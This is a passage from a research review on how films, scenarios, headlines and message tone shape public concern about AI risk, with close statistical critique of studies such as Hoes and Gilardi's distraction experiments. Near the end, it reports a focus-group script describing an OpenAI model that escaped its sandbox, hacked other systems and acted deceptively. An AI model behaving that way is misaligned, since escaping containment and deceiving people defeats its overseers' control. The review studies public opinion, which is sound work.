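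Some indirect evidence supports the fourth account. Psychologists have planted information in stories and then given readers a quiz about the real world. Readers relied on what they had read, but less when the story was fantastic than when it had a familiar setting. Readers may keep facts from an invented world separate from what they know about the real one. If so, a film set in 2029 with time-travelling robots would teach people less about AI than a drama set in an office.

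### Experiments with images, films and stories

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within the Delaware team's 2020 survey. The team randomly assigned people to see pictures of a Terminator robot with the Skynet logo and the film villain Ultron, pictures of two friendly-looking real robots, pictures of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, or no pictures. They also varied the text, so that some people read that AI could "solve many of the world's problems", some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither.

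The pictures alone had no significant effect on support for AI. Neither text had a significant effect compared with no text, but people who read the hopeful text were more supportive than people who read the frightening one (2.59 against 2.41 on the scale from 0 to 4). Pictures and text had a small combined effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who got the hopeful text with the Alexa and Siri pictures, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who got the frightening text with the Skynet and Ultron pictures.

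That gap of almost half a point is between the highest and lowest of 16 groups with about 120 people in each. In groups of that size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the two extremes. The extremes were the combinations in which picture and text matched, which is some reassurance that the gap was not entirely due to chance. Still, looking at a photograph of a film robot is a weak substitute for watching the film.

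In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. People who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. Those with a clearer idea also felt more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The results held two weeks later, a longer delay than in most framing experiments.

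Random assignment supports only the first link in that chain, from the film to the clearer idea. The others are correlations, and students who already liked robots may have scored higher on all the measures involved. With an average of 28 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was large, around 0.75 standard deviations. *Robot and Frank* is also a warm film about friendship. It may well make people readier to have a robot at home, but that wouldn't show how *The Terminator* affects concern about human extinction.

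A short story can have a similar effect. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) gave 75 people either a story about a humanlike robot called Telenoid, a factual leaflet about it, or nothing, and then introduced them to the robot. According to OnFiction (2015), a blog about the psychology of fiction, those who read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the other two groups. Mara and Appel think a story helps people make sense of a machine that would otherwise confuse them. The leaflet described the same robot, so familiarity with the subject probably doesn't explain the result.

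Both experiments found that fiction made robots more acceptable, which is consistent with most of the surveys, but both used fiction about sympathetic machines. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to watch a full-length film about a hostile AI and then measured their concern, their support for regulation and what they did afterwards.

### Written scenarios and "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed story about the next few years in which AI systems speed up AI research. In one of its two endings, the AI systems wipe out humanity. The story received a lot of press attention. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that it influenced the public, because people underestimate exponential growth and so find the speed of events unrealistic. That may be right, but they didn't test it, and no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned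 people to read the scenario.

The closest evidence is a very small test on the forum LessWrong, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*. It surveyed 42 people from the forum's Telegram channel on how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in four ways. About half first imagined being the US president and hearing that China had made a breakthrough in AI. The scenario may have made cooperation seem more likely. The result is very weak evidence about the public, because each group had only about 21 people, all from a community that already thinks about AI a great deal.

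Much larger experiments exist on other distant risks. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding, which in the story left the writer waiting 14 months for a specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert's story on the same issue, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

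| Issue | Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | How close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack | How close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite attack | Policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The risk felt closer to people by almost the same amount in both experiments, but policy attitudes changed much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less polarising. In the second experiment, they replaced two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive, so the change in measurement may explain some of the difference.

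The stories changed attitudes among people who knew little about science funding, but hardly at all among those who knew more. This may limit the effect of a scenario like "AI 2027", because after decades of films about machines taking over, many readers may feel that they already know the plot. The stories seemed to change attitudes mainly by making the issue relevant to people's own lives, and immersion in the story added little. "AI 2027" is about laboratories and governments, so most readers will not see their own lives in it. A researcher could test whether this matters by giving one group the original and another a version set in their own town.

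### *The Day After*

Campaigners who hope that a film could change opinion about AI often have in mind *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri that the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched it. President Reagan, who saw it in advance, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Trippenbach and colleagues, citing a 1989 study by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, count the film among those that raised the salience of an issue and mobilised the public.

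Nobody assigned viewers at random, so a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Other news that week could also explain any rise in Americans' worry about nuclear war during November. Two days after the broadcast, the West German parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles, and a day later the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva. Researchers can partly account for these events by comparing viewers with non-viewers over the same days, but non-viewers would have heard about the film from colleagues and the press.

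Even if the film did change opinion, Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that one about AI would do the same. The audience could relate the nuclear film to real events. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, even schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and millions of people remembered the bombing of Europe and Asia in the Second World War. This argument is plausible but slightly overstated for the United States, where the mainland cities had not been bombed and much of the audience in 1983 was too young to remember the war.

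The more important difference is probably that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Viewers of *The Day After* already knew that nuclear weapons existed and could destroy Kansas City. They could also see what a government might do about it, since arms control was already under discussion. A film about AI would have to explain how software could kill everyone, to viewers who have seen it happen many times in fiction.

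## Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Researchers can choose who reads a headline, a control they did not have over the audience for *The Day After*. In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed Americans and Britons news headlines about AI and then asked what they expected from the technology. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses than people who haven't. The university's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presents the results as the first systematic data on the question.

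### The headlines and the questions

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions to the stories. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's described the harm it does now, and the third's described its benefits. The control group read no headlines.

ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines, which were originally real, in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone or political slant. Otherwise, people might have reacted to a tabloid's sensational tone rather than to its subject. But sensational coverage is part of what worries people about extinction stories, and a sober rewrite may hold readers' attention less than the original. The results therefore apply best to sober reporting.

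All the participants came from Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology. Nobody took part twice.

| Date (2024) | Participants | Main ratings | Registered hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1 to 5) | 18 |
| 21 May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact (1 to 10) | 27 |
| 13 June | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1 to 5 and 1 to 10), likelihood and impact (1 to 10) | 24 |

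Hoes and Gilardi changed the ratings because they became unhappy with their first question. In February they asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems, and called the answer capability. A high rating could mean that someone expected AI to cause the problem, or only that they thought it could. Hoes and Gilardi also suspected that people were confusing how likely a problem was with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately about likelihood, the chance that something would happen within the next ten years, and impact, how significant it would be if it did. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

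In February and May, participants each rated one randomly chosen statement about extinction-type risks, one about present harms and one about benefits. In June, participants rated every statement, in random order.

### Extinction headlines made catastrophe seem more possible

People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it than the control group did. The difference on the five-point scale was 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, and both results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. If a quarter of the readers raised their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs, the average would rise by 0.25 points.

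The ten-point scale gave weaker evidence. The increase was 0.31 points (P = 0.04 before correction and 0.25 after). If people had stretched their answers to fit the longer scale, the 0.25-point effect on the shorter scale would have become about 0.56 points. That is within the 95% interval for the observed increase, about 0.01 to 0.61, so the two scales don't contradict each other.

If people had ignored the headlines, their concern about present harms would have stayed the same whether or not the distraction hypothesis was true, so the test depends on the headlines having had an effect. However, Hoes and Gilardi report estimates in the article only for AI's perceived capability to cause extinction, not for the perceived likelihood or impact of extinction. Their statement that the headlines raised concern about catastrophe therefore rests on the capability question, which they themselves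 had found unsatisfactory.

### Mixed effects on present harms

The distraction hypothesis predicts that extinction headlines lower ratings of present harms. The table gives the seven estimates that Hoes and Gilardi report. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published coefficients and P values. Where the article prints a P value as 0.00, the table uses a value just under 0.005, which gives the widest interval consistent with the printed figure.

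| Rating of present harms | Date | Effect in points | P | Corrected P | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
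| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 | −0.71 to −0.13 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.18 to 0.40 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce. Before correction, four are significant, including three increases. After correction, only the February increase in capability remains significant, although the May fall in impact misses the usual threshold by 0.001.

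Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds the increases unsurprising. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he argues that learning a new reason to fear something doesn't usually make people less afraid of its other dangers. He thinks the headlines about extinction clearly raised concern about present harms, and by at least as much as the headlines about present harms did. "Clearly" overstates the evidence for an increase, which comes mostly from the capability question. The June estimates for likelihood and impact are compatible with a small rise, a small fall or no change.

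The increase in perceived capability may also have little to do with concern. A headline about extinction implies that AI is very powerful, and readers who come to believe this may conclude that it can also spread misinformation and replace workers. If so, they should also rate it as more capable of doing good. Hoes and Gilardi asked about benefits, so their data could test this explanation, but the article gives no estimate of how extinction headlines affected the ratings of benefits.

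### How much distraction the June result leaves possible

In June, extinction headlines raised the perceived impact of present harms by 0.11 points, with a P value of 0.45. That is not significant, but only the 95% interval shows how large a fall the result leaves possible. The two published numbers are enough to calculate that interval:

- A P value of 0.45 leaves 22.5% of a normal distribution in each tail, which puts the estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero.
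- Standard error: 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146
- Margin of error: 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ 0.29
- 95% interval: 0.11 ± 0.29, or about −0.18 to 0.40

At the lower end of the range, the headlines could have reduced the perceived impact of present harms by as much as 0.18 points, though rounding in the published numbers could move each end by a couple of hundredths. A fall of that size would result if 18 in every 100 readers lowered their rating by one point and nobody else changed theirs. This is small, but it is more than half of the 0.31 points by which the headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause extinction, on a scale of the same length.

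Whether the result rules out distraction depends on how much distraction would matter, and Hoes and Gilardi set no limit in the article. If they had decided in advance to treat any fall of less than 0.25 points as negligible, they could have concluded that the headlines did not distract people to any important degree, because the whole June interval lies above −0.25. They could not have concluded this with a limit of 0.1 points.

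The interval is surprisingly wide for an experiment with 4,800 people. With 1,200 in each group, a standard error of 0.146 would require a standard deviation of about 3.6. That is hard to believe on a scale from 1 to 10, where even a group split evenly between the two extremes would have a standard deviation of 4.5. More likely, each person answered only some of the questions. If the standard deviation was between 1.8 and 2.5, roughly 300 to 600 people per group would produce this standard error.

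To narrow the margin of error from 0.29 to 0.1, researchers would need about eight times as many answers, which would mean almost 40,000 participants under the June design. Asking every participant the impact question would be cheaper.

### The fall in perceived impact in May

The best evidence for distraction is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of present harms in May. Hoes and Gilardi call it a trend and give more weight to the June experiment, which did not reproduce it. That is reasonable, but the June result does not show that the May fall was due to chance.

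The two estimates differ by 0.53 points. The standard error of that difference is at most about 0.21, so if the true effect were the same in both experiments, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. This somewhat exaggerates the conflict, because the May result attracts attention for being extreme. Still, the gap may reflect a real difference between the two experiments rather than chance.

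Nationality might explain why the May and June results differ. Half of the participants in May were British, while all of those in June were American. If extinction headlines distracted only British readers, they would have lowered the average in May and had no effect in June. The article does not separate the results by country, but Hoes and Gilardi have made their data and code public, so other researchers can check.

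The number of statements also changed. People who read five headlines about extinction and then rated a single present harm may have thought it minor compared with extinction, while people who rated a whole list of present harms may have compared those harms with one another. If so, the fall in May came from how people used the scale, and they may have cared about bias and misinformation as much as before.

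A crude average of the two estimates, weighted by their precision, is a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.06. It uses the largest standard error that the published P value allows for May, and a smaller one would make the average more negative. Averaging is also doubtful when the two results disagree this much. Still, the combined evidence on impact leans slightly towards distraction.

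The likelihood ratings complicate this further, because they rose by 0.36 points in May. After reading about extinction, people seemed to find present harms more likely but less serious. If the control group had rated both likelihood and seriousness at 7, multiplying them as a rough measure of expected harm would give 7 × 7 = 49 for that group and 7.36 × 6.58 = 48.4 for people who read the headlines, which is almost the same. We could then infer little about overall concern from either change.

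### Petitions, AI policy and the reverse effect

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes. In February they asked whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and would sign one. In May they added support for AI governance and policies, how powerful people thought AI was, and their feelings towards it. The article gives no results for any of these. For the planned analyses, Hoes and Gilardi refer readers to the preregistrations and to an appendix with a "populated" analysis plan, a document in which researchers report the result of each analysis they registered.

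The published article covers perceived risk, not policy support or action. In the climate experiment by Tohidi and colleagues, articles raised concern without raising support for policy overall, which is a good reason not to infer support from concern. Extinction headlines might leave people just as aware of biased hiring software but less willing to support a law against it. Or they might make people more willing to sign any petition about AI, whatever danger it addresses.

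Support for a general petition on responsible development would not settle the question either, because people could sign it out of fear of extinction, anger about fake pornography, or both. A better test would offer separate petitions on extinction and present harms and let people sign either, both or neither. An increase in signatures on the extinction petition would show that the headlines moved people to act, and a decrease on the other would show that the headlines distracted people from present harms.

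In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank AI's possible effects, first by impact and later by likelihood as well. Rankings are closer to what many people mean by distraction, because one item can rise only if another falls. With ratings, somebody can give extinction and misinformation 8 out of 10 each and still focus entirely on one of them. But rankings can also suggest distraction where there is none. If extinction became more worrying, present harms would drop a place even when people worried about them as much as ever. Both results would be useful, but the article includes only the ratings.

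The first two experiments also included a question about the importance of other issues in society. The answers could show whether extinction headlines draw attention away from problems unrelated to AI, but the article gives no result for this question either.

Headlines about present harms could also distract people from extinction, making it seem less important. The experiments were well suited to testing this because one group read only about present harms and then rated extinction too. However, Hoes and Gilardi give no coefficient or P value for this comparison in the article. A chart shows each group's average ratings for June, but the discussion covers only the effects of extinction headlines. The published evidence therefore includes seven estimates of how extinction headlines affect concern about present harms, but none of the reverse effect.

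### Whether people worry more about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk. In June, participants in every group rated present harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal.

Mowshowitz objects that this shows only that people consider extinction less likely, not that they are less concerned about it. He has a point, because none of the three questions asked people how worried they were, and people can worry more about a small chance of a serious illness than about a cold they are sure to catch. The likelihood question also favoured present harms because it covered the next ten years. Misinformation and bias already exist, while somebody who fears extinction may expect it later.

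The equal impact ratings are odd, since it is hard to see how job losses could be as significant as the end of humanity. The scale may be part of the reason, because a person who rates job losses 9 out of 10 can rate extinction only one point higher, however much worse she thinks it is. Others may have found extinction so far-fetched that they did not take the question literally. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how people would divide their attention between the two.

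The distraction test does not depend on which danger worries people more to begin with, because extinction headlines could reduce their concern about present harms in either case.

### 69 hypotheses and changed measures

Hoes and Gilardi registered the distraction hypothesis for all three experiments, as hypothesis 1a in February and hypothesis 2 in May and June. So although the experiments had 69 registered hypotheses between them, they did not pick this one out of the results. They also documented their changes between experiments. This makes it unlikely that they redesigned the questions to get the answer they wanted. Repeating the capability, likelihood and impact questions with new people in June is what a careful researcher would do after two inconsistent results.

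The large number of tests makes the fall in May less impressive. If none of the 27 hypotheses registered for that experiment had been true and the tests were independent, there would still have been a 13% chance that at least one gave a P value below 0.005. Correcting for multiple tests brings the result to the edge of significance.

The conclusion does not depend on that correction. Without it, three significant results count against distraction and one supports it, which is still not a consistent pattern of distraction. The correction makes the supporting result non-significant, along with two of the three significant increases.

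The changed measures are more of a problem. The clearest evidence against distraction came from the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi considered ambiguous. The likelihood and impact questions are better, but each appeared in only two experiments, and the results for impact differed between the two. The title states that extinction narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms. In the results section, Hoes and Gilardi say more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, and the evidence supports that claim. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's press release that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, which is also about right.

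### Five headlines in 2024

Reading five headlines and their lead texts probably takes a minute or two. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, so the ratings show what people thought right after reading. Distraction might take longer to develop. Somebody who sees extinction stories every week for a year may eventually stop reading about biased software, and an experiment with a single short exposure could not detect that.

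A newspaper also has limited space. If an editor prints a story about extinction instead of one about biased software, readers lose whatever the second story would have taught them. Comparing the extinction group with a control group that read nothing leaves this loss out. Suppose stories about present harms raise concern about those harms by 0.3 points, and stories about extinction raise it by 0.1. An editor who prints the extinction story instead leaves that concern 0.2 points lower than it would have been. To measure this sort of distraction, researchers should compare the extinction group with the group that read about present harms. The article gives no coefficient for that comparison. If Mowshowitz is right that the two sets of headlines raised concern about present harms by similar amounts, the loss would be close to zero, but he seems to have judged this from the chart.

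Longer exposure may have much larger effects on beliefs about extinction. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard University in March 2026 before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Among the 89 people who answered both times, those with little prior familiarity with the subject changed their minds most. Of this group, 60% raised their estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. The median estimate after the event was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

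These numbers are not comparable with Hoes and Gilardi's. The audience chose to come, there was no control group, and people who have just listened to an author may want to please him. Kestin and Soares also did not ask about present harms, so we can't tell from the survey whether the event distracted anybody from them. But if an evening of listening to arguments changes beliefs about extinction much more than reading five headlines does, it might also have side effects that the headlines were too weak to produce.

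Because the changes were larger among newcomers, the date of the headline experiments matters. In the first half of 2024, ChatGPT was less than two years old, and many participants may have thought little about extinction before. If more people have since heard the warnings, five headlines would probably change fewer minds today. The average ratings from 2024 are also likely to be out of date. The finding that the headlines did not consistently distract people from present harms may be less dated, because it depends on how people's concerns relate to each other rather than how high they are, but only a new experiment could confirm this.

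### Reactions to the result

No independent replication or formal reply in the journal appears to have been published, and most of the discussion has taken place online. Mowshowitz called the result "rather definitive". He also complained that Hoes had described worries about extinction as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. But he thought this made the finding more credible, because any bias on her part would have favoured the distraction hypothesis.

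The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, conceded that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which the experiments measured, from the coalitions of campaign groups that try to influence policy. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post found the result plausible for people with only a superficial interest in AI, but said he had often seen committed members of either camp dismiss the other's concerns. The experiments can't rule this out, because a general sample contains few such people. If they also write to politicians and run campaigns, they may influence policy more than the average reader does.

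Critics who say extinction warnings are a distraction are often thinking of institutions too. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument from the premises that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. Each of these could happen even if newspaper readers stayed as concerned about bias as before.

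Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) interpret the experiments similarly in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of treating AI as human. They accept the experiments as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from present harms, but consider it an open question whether the warnings affect the political agenda, research funding, the choice of experts and the attention of regulators. A survey experiment could test part of this by asking legislators' staff, journalists or grant-makers to divide a fixed budget or a day's coverage between extinction risks and present harms.

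## Fear, hope and individual victims

Hoes and Gilardi compared headlines about different dangers. A campaigner who has chosen to warn about extinction still has to choose a tone and decide whether to describe one person's suffering or give the numbers. Several researchers have tested these choices by keeping the danger the same and changing how a message describes it.

### A frightening article and a hopeful one

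For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested the effect of tone by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on existential risk. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one highlighted promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

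The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. People rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Among those who read the fearful article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing 1 was a third of the control group's. If each group had about 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the share choosing 7 is about 3 to 11 percentage points. The fearful article clearly had some effect, but more than 90% of its readers chose a rating below 7.

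According to Roniger's analysis, fear was the main reason for the increase, but readers also found the fearful article less credible, which made the increase smaller. Campaigners who make a warning more frightening may therefore gain less than they expect, because some readers will doubt it.

Roniger then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher in all three article groups than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, but the three article groups did not differ significantly from one another, so their ranking could be due to chance.

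The experiment could also have missed a real difference. With 300 people per group, the margin of error for a difference between two articles is about 0.16 standard deviations. An observed difference just short of significance could reflect a true advantage of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, which is more than the climate articles in Tohidi and colleagues' experiment added to concern. The hopeful article might be considerably better than the fearful one for this purpose, or slightly worse.

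The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more afraid while reading were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to. Women and older people were also more supportive. The question briefly summarized different opinions about a pause, so respondents saw the opposing view before they answered.

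Hope may therefore increase support for a regulator but reduce support for a pause. Someone who reads that researchers are making progress on safety may conclude both that an agency could regulate AI well and that there is no need to stop development. Campaigners for a pause and campaigners for a regulator would then want the public to read different articles, even if they agree about the danger.

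Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were also more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about the risks and start a conversation about them in the next six months. These effects were fairly small, and nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

Roniger acknowledges her study's weaknesses. It was her first of this kind, she had one summer to do it, and she tested many things without firm hypotheses, which makes false positives more likely. She also used only one article for each tone, writing all three herself to keep them comparable. When a reader suggested that something other than emotion might explain the results, she agreed that the articles differed in other ways too. Using several articles for each tone would show whether the results depend on the particular texts.

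### The belief that regulation can work

The fearful article did not win the most support for the new agency, even though people who felt more afraid were more supportive of it. Roniger attributes this to efficacy, the belief that regulation can work. Readers of the hopeful article expected regulation to be more effective and found their article more credible, which may have made up for their feeling less afraid.

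Health psychologists have long held a similar view, that frightening messages work best when people also learn about something effective they can do. A smoker who is sure he can't quit may stop reading a warning that cigarettes will kill him. Trippenbach and colleagues expect extinction warnings to fail for a related reason, that reminders of death make people defensive. But in Roniger's experiment, the article with no hopeful content still raised support for both the agency and the pause, so a warning can evidently work without describing a solution.

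It is also unclear whether the hopeful article raised efficacy by giving readers hope. It described efforts to reduce the risk, and many readers probably hadn't heard of them, so in Coppock's terms it supplied new information as well as a frame. A gloomy article that described the same efforts might have raised efficacy just as much. A researcher could test this with four articles, varying the tone and the description of a remedy separately.

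*Understanding support for AI regulation* found that people's judgement of existing policy mattered, but someone can believe that today's rules are too weak and also doubt that stronger ones would work. The study also links fear that AI may become uncontrollable with concern that there is too little regulation. Fear may therefore help persuade people that current rules are inadequate without persuading them that a new law would be effective.

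An experiment on climate policy gives better evidence that a sense of efficacy can be created. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports this online experiment, in which about 6,000 people took part, on the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law. Learning about the law only slightly strengthened people's belief that the government responds to citizens (by 0.07 standard deviations). A short fictional film about campaigners, loosely presented as the story behind the law, strengthened it by 0.5 standard deviations.

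The film also increased information-gathering about climate marches by 54% and donations to lobbying organisations by 19%, while information about the law alone had no effect on advocacy. The belief at issue was that politicians listen, which is different from believing that a rule will work once they pass it. Because a film affects emotions as well as beliefs, Page and colleagues say only that both may have driven the effect. Still, a message that raises people's sense of efficacy seems able to increase action on climate change, whereas gloomy messages reduced effort in the 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues.

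British message tests suggest that hopeful messages need a concrete plan. *UK Compass* asked people to rate five policy messages from 0 to 100, moment by moment. The highest-scoring messages named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Messages with a positive vision but no plan scored well at first, but their ratings fell sharply when people reflected on them, and they also divided people by party. With only five messages, it is hard to separate the effect of structure from that of wording. Still, the difference between first and later reactions matters for Roniger's experiment, which measured opinion just after people had read the article.

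*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports how American focus groups responded to an optimistic script about AI in the summer of 2026. Participants did not believe many of its claims about rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. The hopeful article in Roniger's experiment made the more modest claim that people could do something about the risk.

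### One victim or many

People often respond more strongly to harm to one named person than to statistics about many, a pattern psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people gave more to help one child with cancer than to help a group of eight, but only when the appeal gave identifying details such as name, age and a photograph.

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward's team tested the effect with stories about AI. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed an individual victim, and the other gave the scale of the problem in statistics. ChatGPT drafted the stories, and the researchers edited the versions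 to match in length and tone.

Participants rated their concern before and after reading, and it rose with both versions of the story. Nobody read an unrelated story for comparison, so part of the rise might have come from answering the same question twice or from guessing what the researchers wanted. Comparing the two versions avoids this problem because both groups answered twice and read about AI.

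Stories with individual victims raised concern by 0.06 points more than stories with statistics (P = 0.016, approximate 95% interval 0.01 to 0.11). That is equivalent to six more readers in every hundred raising their rating by one point. Based on the standard error, the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the advantage was probably real but small. A campaigner with good statistics and no suitable victim would lose little by using the statistics.

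The most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was set in the future, while the others came from news reports. A warning about something that hasn't happened can therefore be as gripping as a real case, at least when the weapon and the way it kills are easy to picture.

It is less obvious how to write such a story about a loss of control. Extinction would kill everyone, so any single victim is an arbitrary choice, and the writer has to decide how the AI system causes it. One LessWrong commenter doubted that Ward's finding would carry over to existential risk, because scenarios specific enough to be vivid seem to backfire. That is plausible, since every added detail gives a sceptical reader something to dispute. But the commenter offered no test of this, and Ward's team did not test it either, as their stories included no AI system that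 escapes human control.

A real incident may have the same effect as an individual victim. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious instead described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed believable.

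Engagious describes the effect as sizable, but the two rounds were weeks apart and the scripts differed in other ways. The second script also acknowledged that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. An experiment could separate the effects of these changes by randomly assigning people to hear about the incident or the executives' warnings, but it would need many more people than a few focus groups provide.

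### Whether vividness explains the effect

Ward's team thinks that individual victims increased concern because they made the stories more vivid. The evidence is a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that seems to pass through an intermediate step from the part that doesn't. The team looked at two possible steps, how vivid people found the story and how controllable the risk seemed. In the table, positive numbers mean more concern after a story with an individual victim than after one with statistics.

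| Part of the difference in concern | Points | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole difference | 0.06 | P = 0.016 |
| Through vividness | 0.04 | 95% interval 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Through perceived control | −0.002 | 95% interval −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Remainder | 0.02 | P = 0.42 |

The figure for vividness is the product of two others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rated the stories with individual victims 0.4 points more vivid, and that among people who read the same version, each extra point of vividness went with 0.1 points more concern. The part of the effect on concern that passes through vividness would then be 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 points.

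As in the experiment with *Robot and Frank*, random assignment supports only the first of these numbers, because the researchers did not decide who found a story vivid. Anxious people may find any story about danger vivid and also become more concerned after reading it. Or the concern may come first, and readers alarmed by a story may then remember it as vivid. In either case, the calculation would show an effect of vividness that did not exist.

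Vividness may also be a proxy for another difference between the versions. A story about one person is usually sadder than a set of figures, and readers can more easily imagine themselves in that person's place. If sadness raised concern and people rated sad stories as more vivid, the table would look much the same.

Ward's team concludes that vividness fully accounts for the effect, because the part that vividness doesn't explain is not significant. But the P value of 0.42 implies an interval for that part of about −0.03 to 0.07 points, and the upper end is larger than the whole effect. Some other consequence of having an individual victim could therefore matter as much as vividness. The data fit the vividness explanation and count against perceived control, whose interval is narrow and centred close to zero.

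To test the effect of vividness directly, researchers could write plain and vivid versions of both the statistical stories and the stories about individuals, adding sights and sounds to the vivid ones. If the vivid statistics raised concern as much as the vivid story about a victim, campaigners would not need to feature an individual victim. Roniger's account of fear, credibility and efficacy also needs a test that varies those factors directly, because she varied which articles people read, not their feelings or beliefs.

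### An evening at Harvard

Ward's stories and Roniger's articles were short, but the people Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard on 11 March 2026 attended an event lasting about an hour. It consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone, 35 minutes of conversation led by Kestin, and 13 minutes of audience questions. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, including that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

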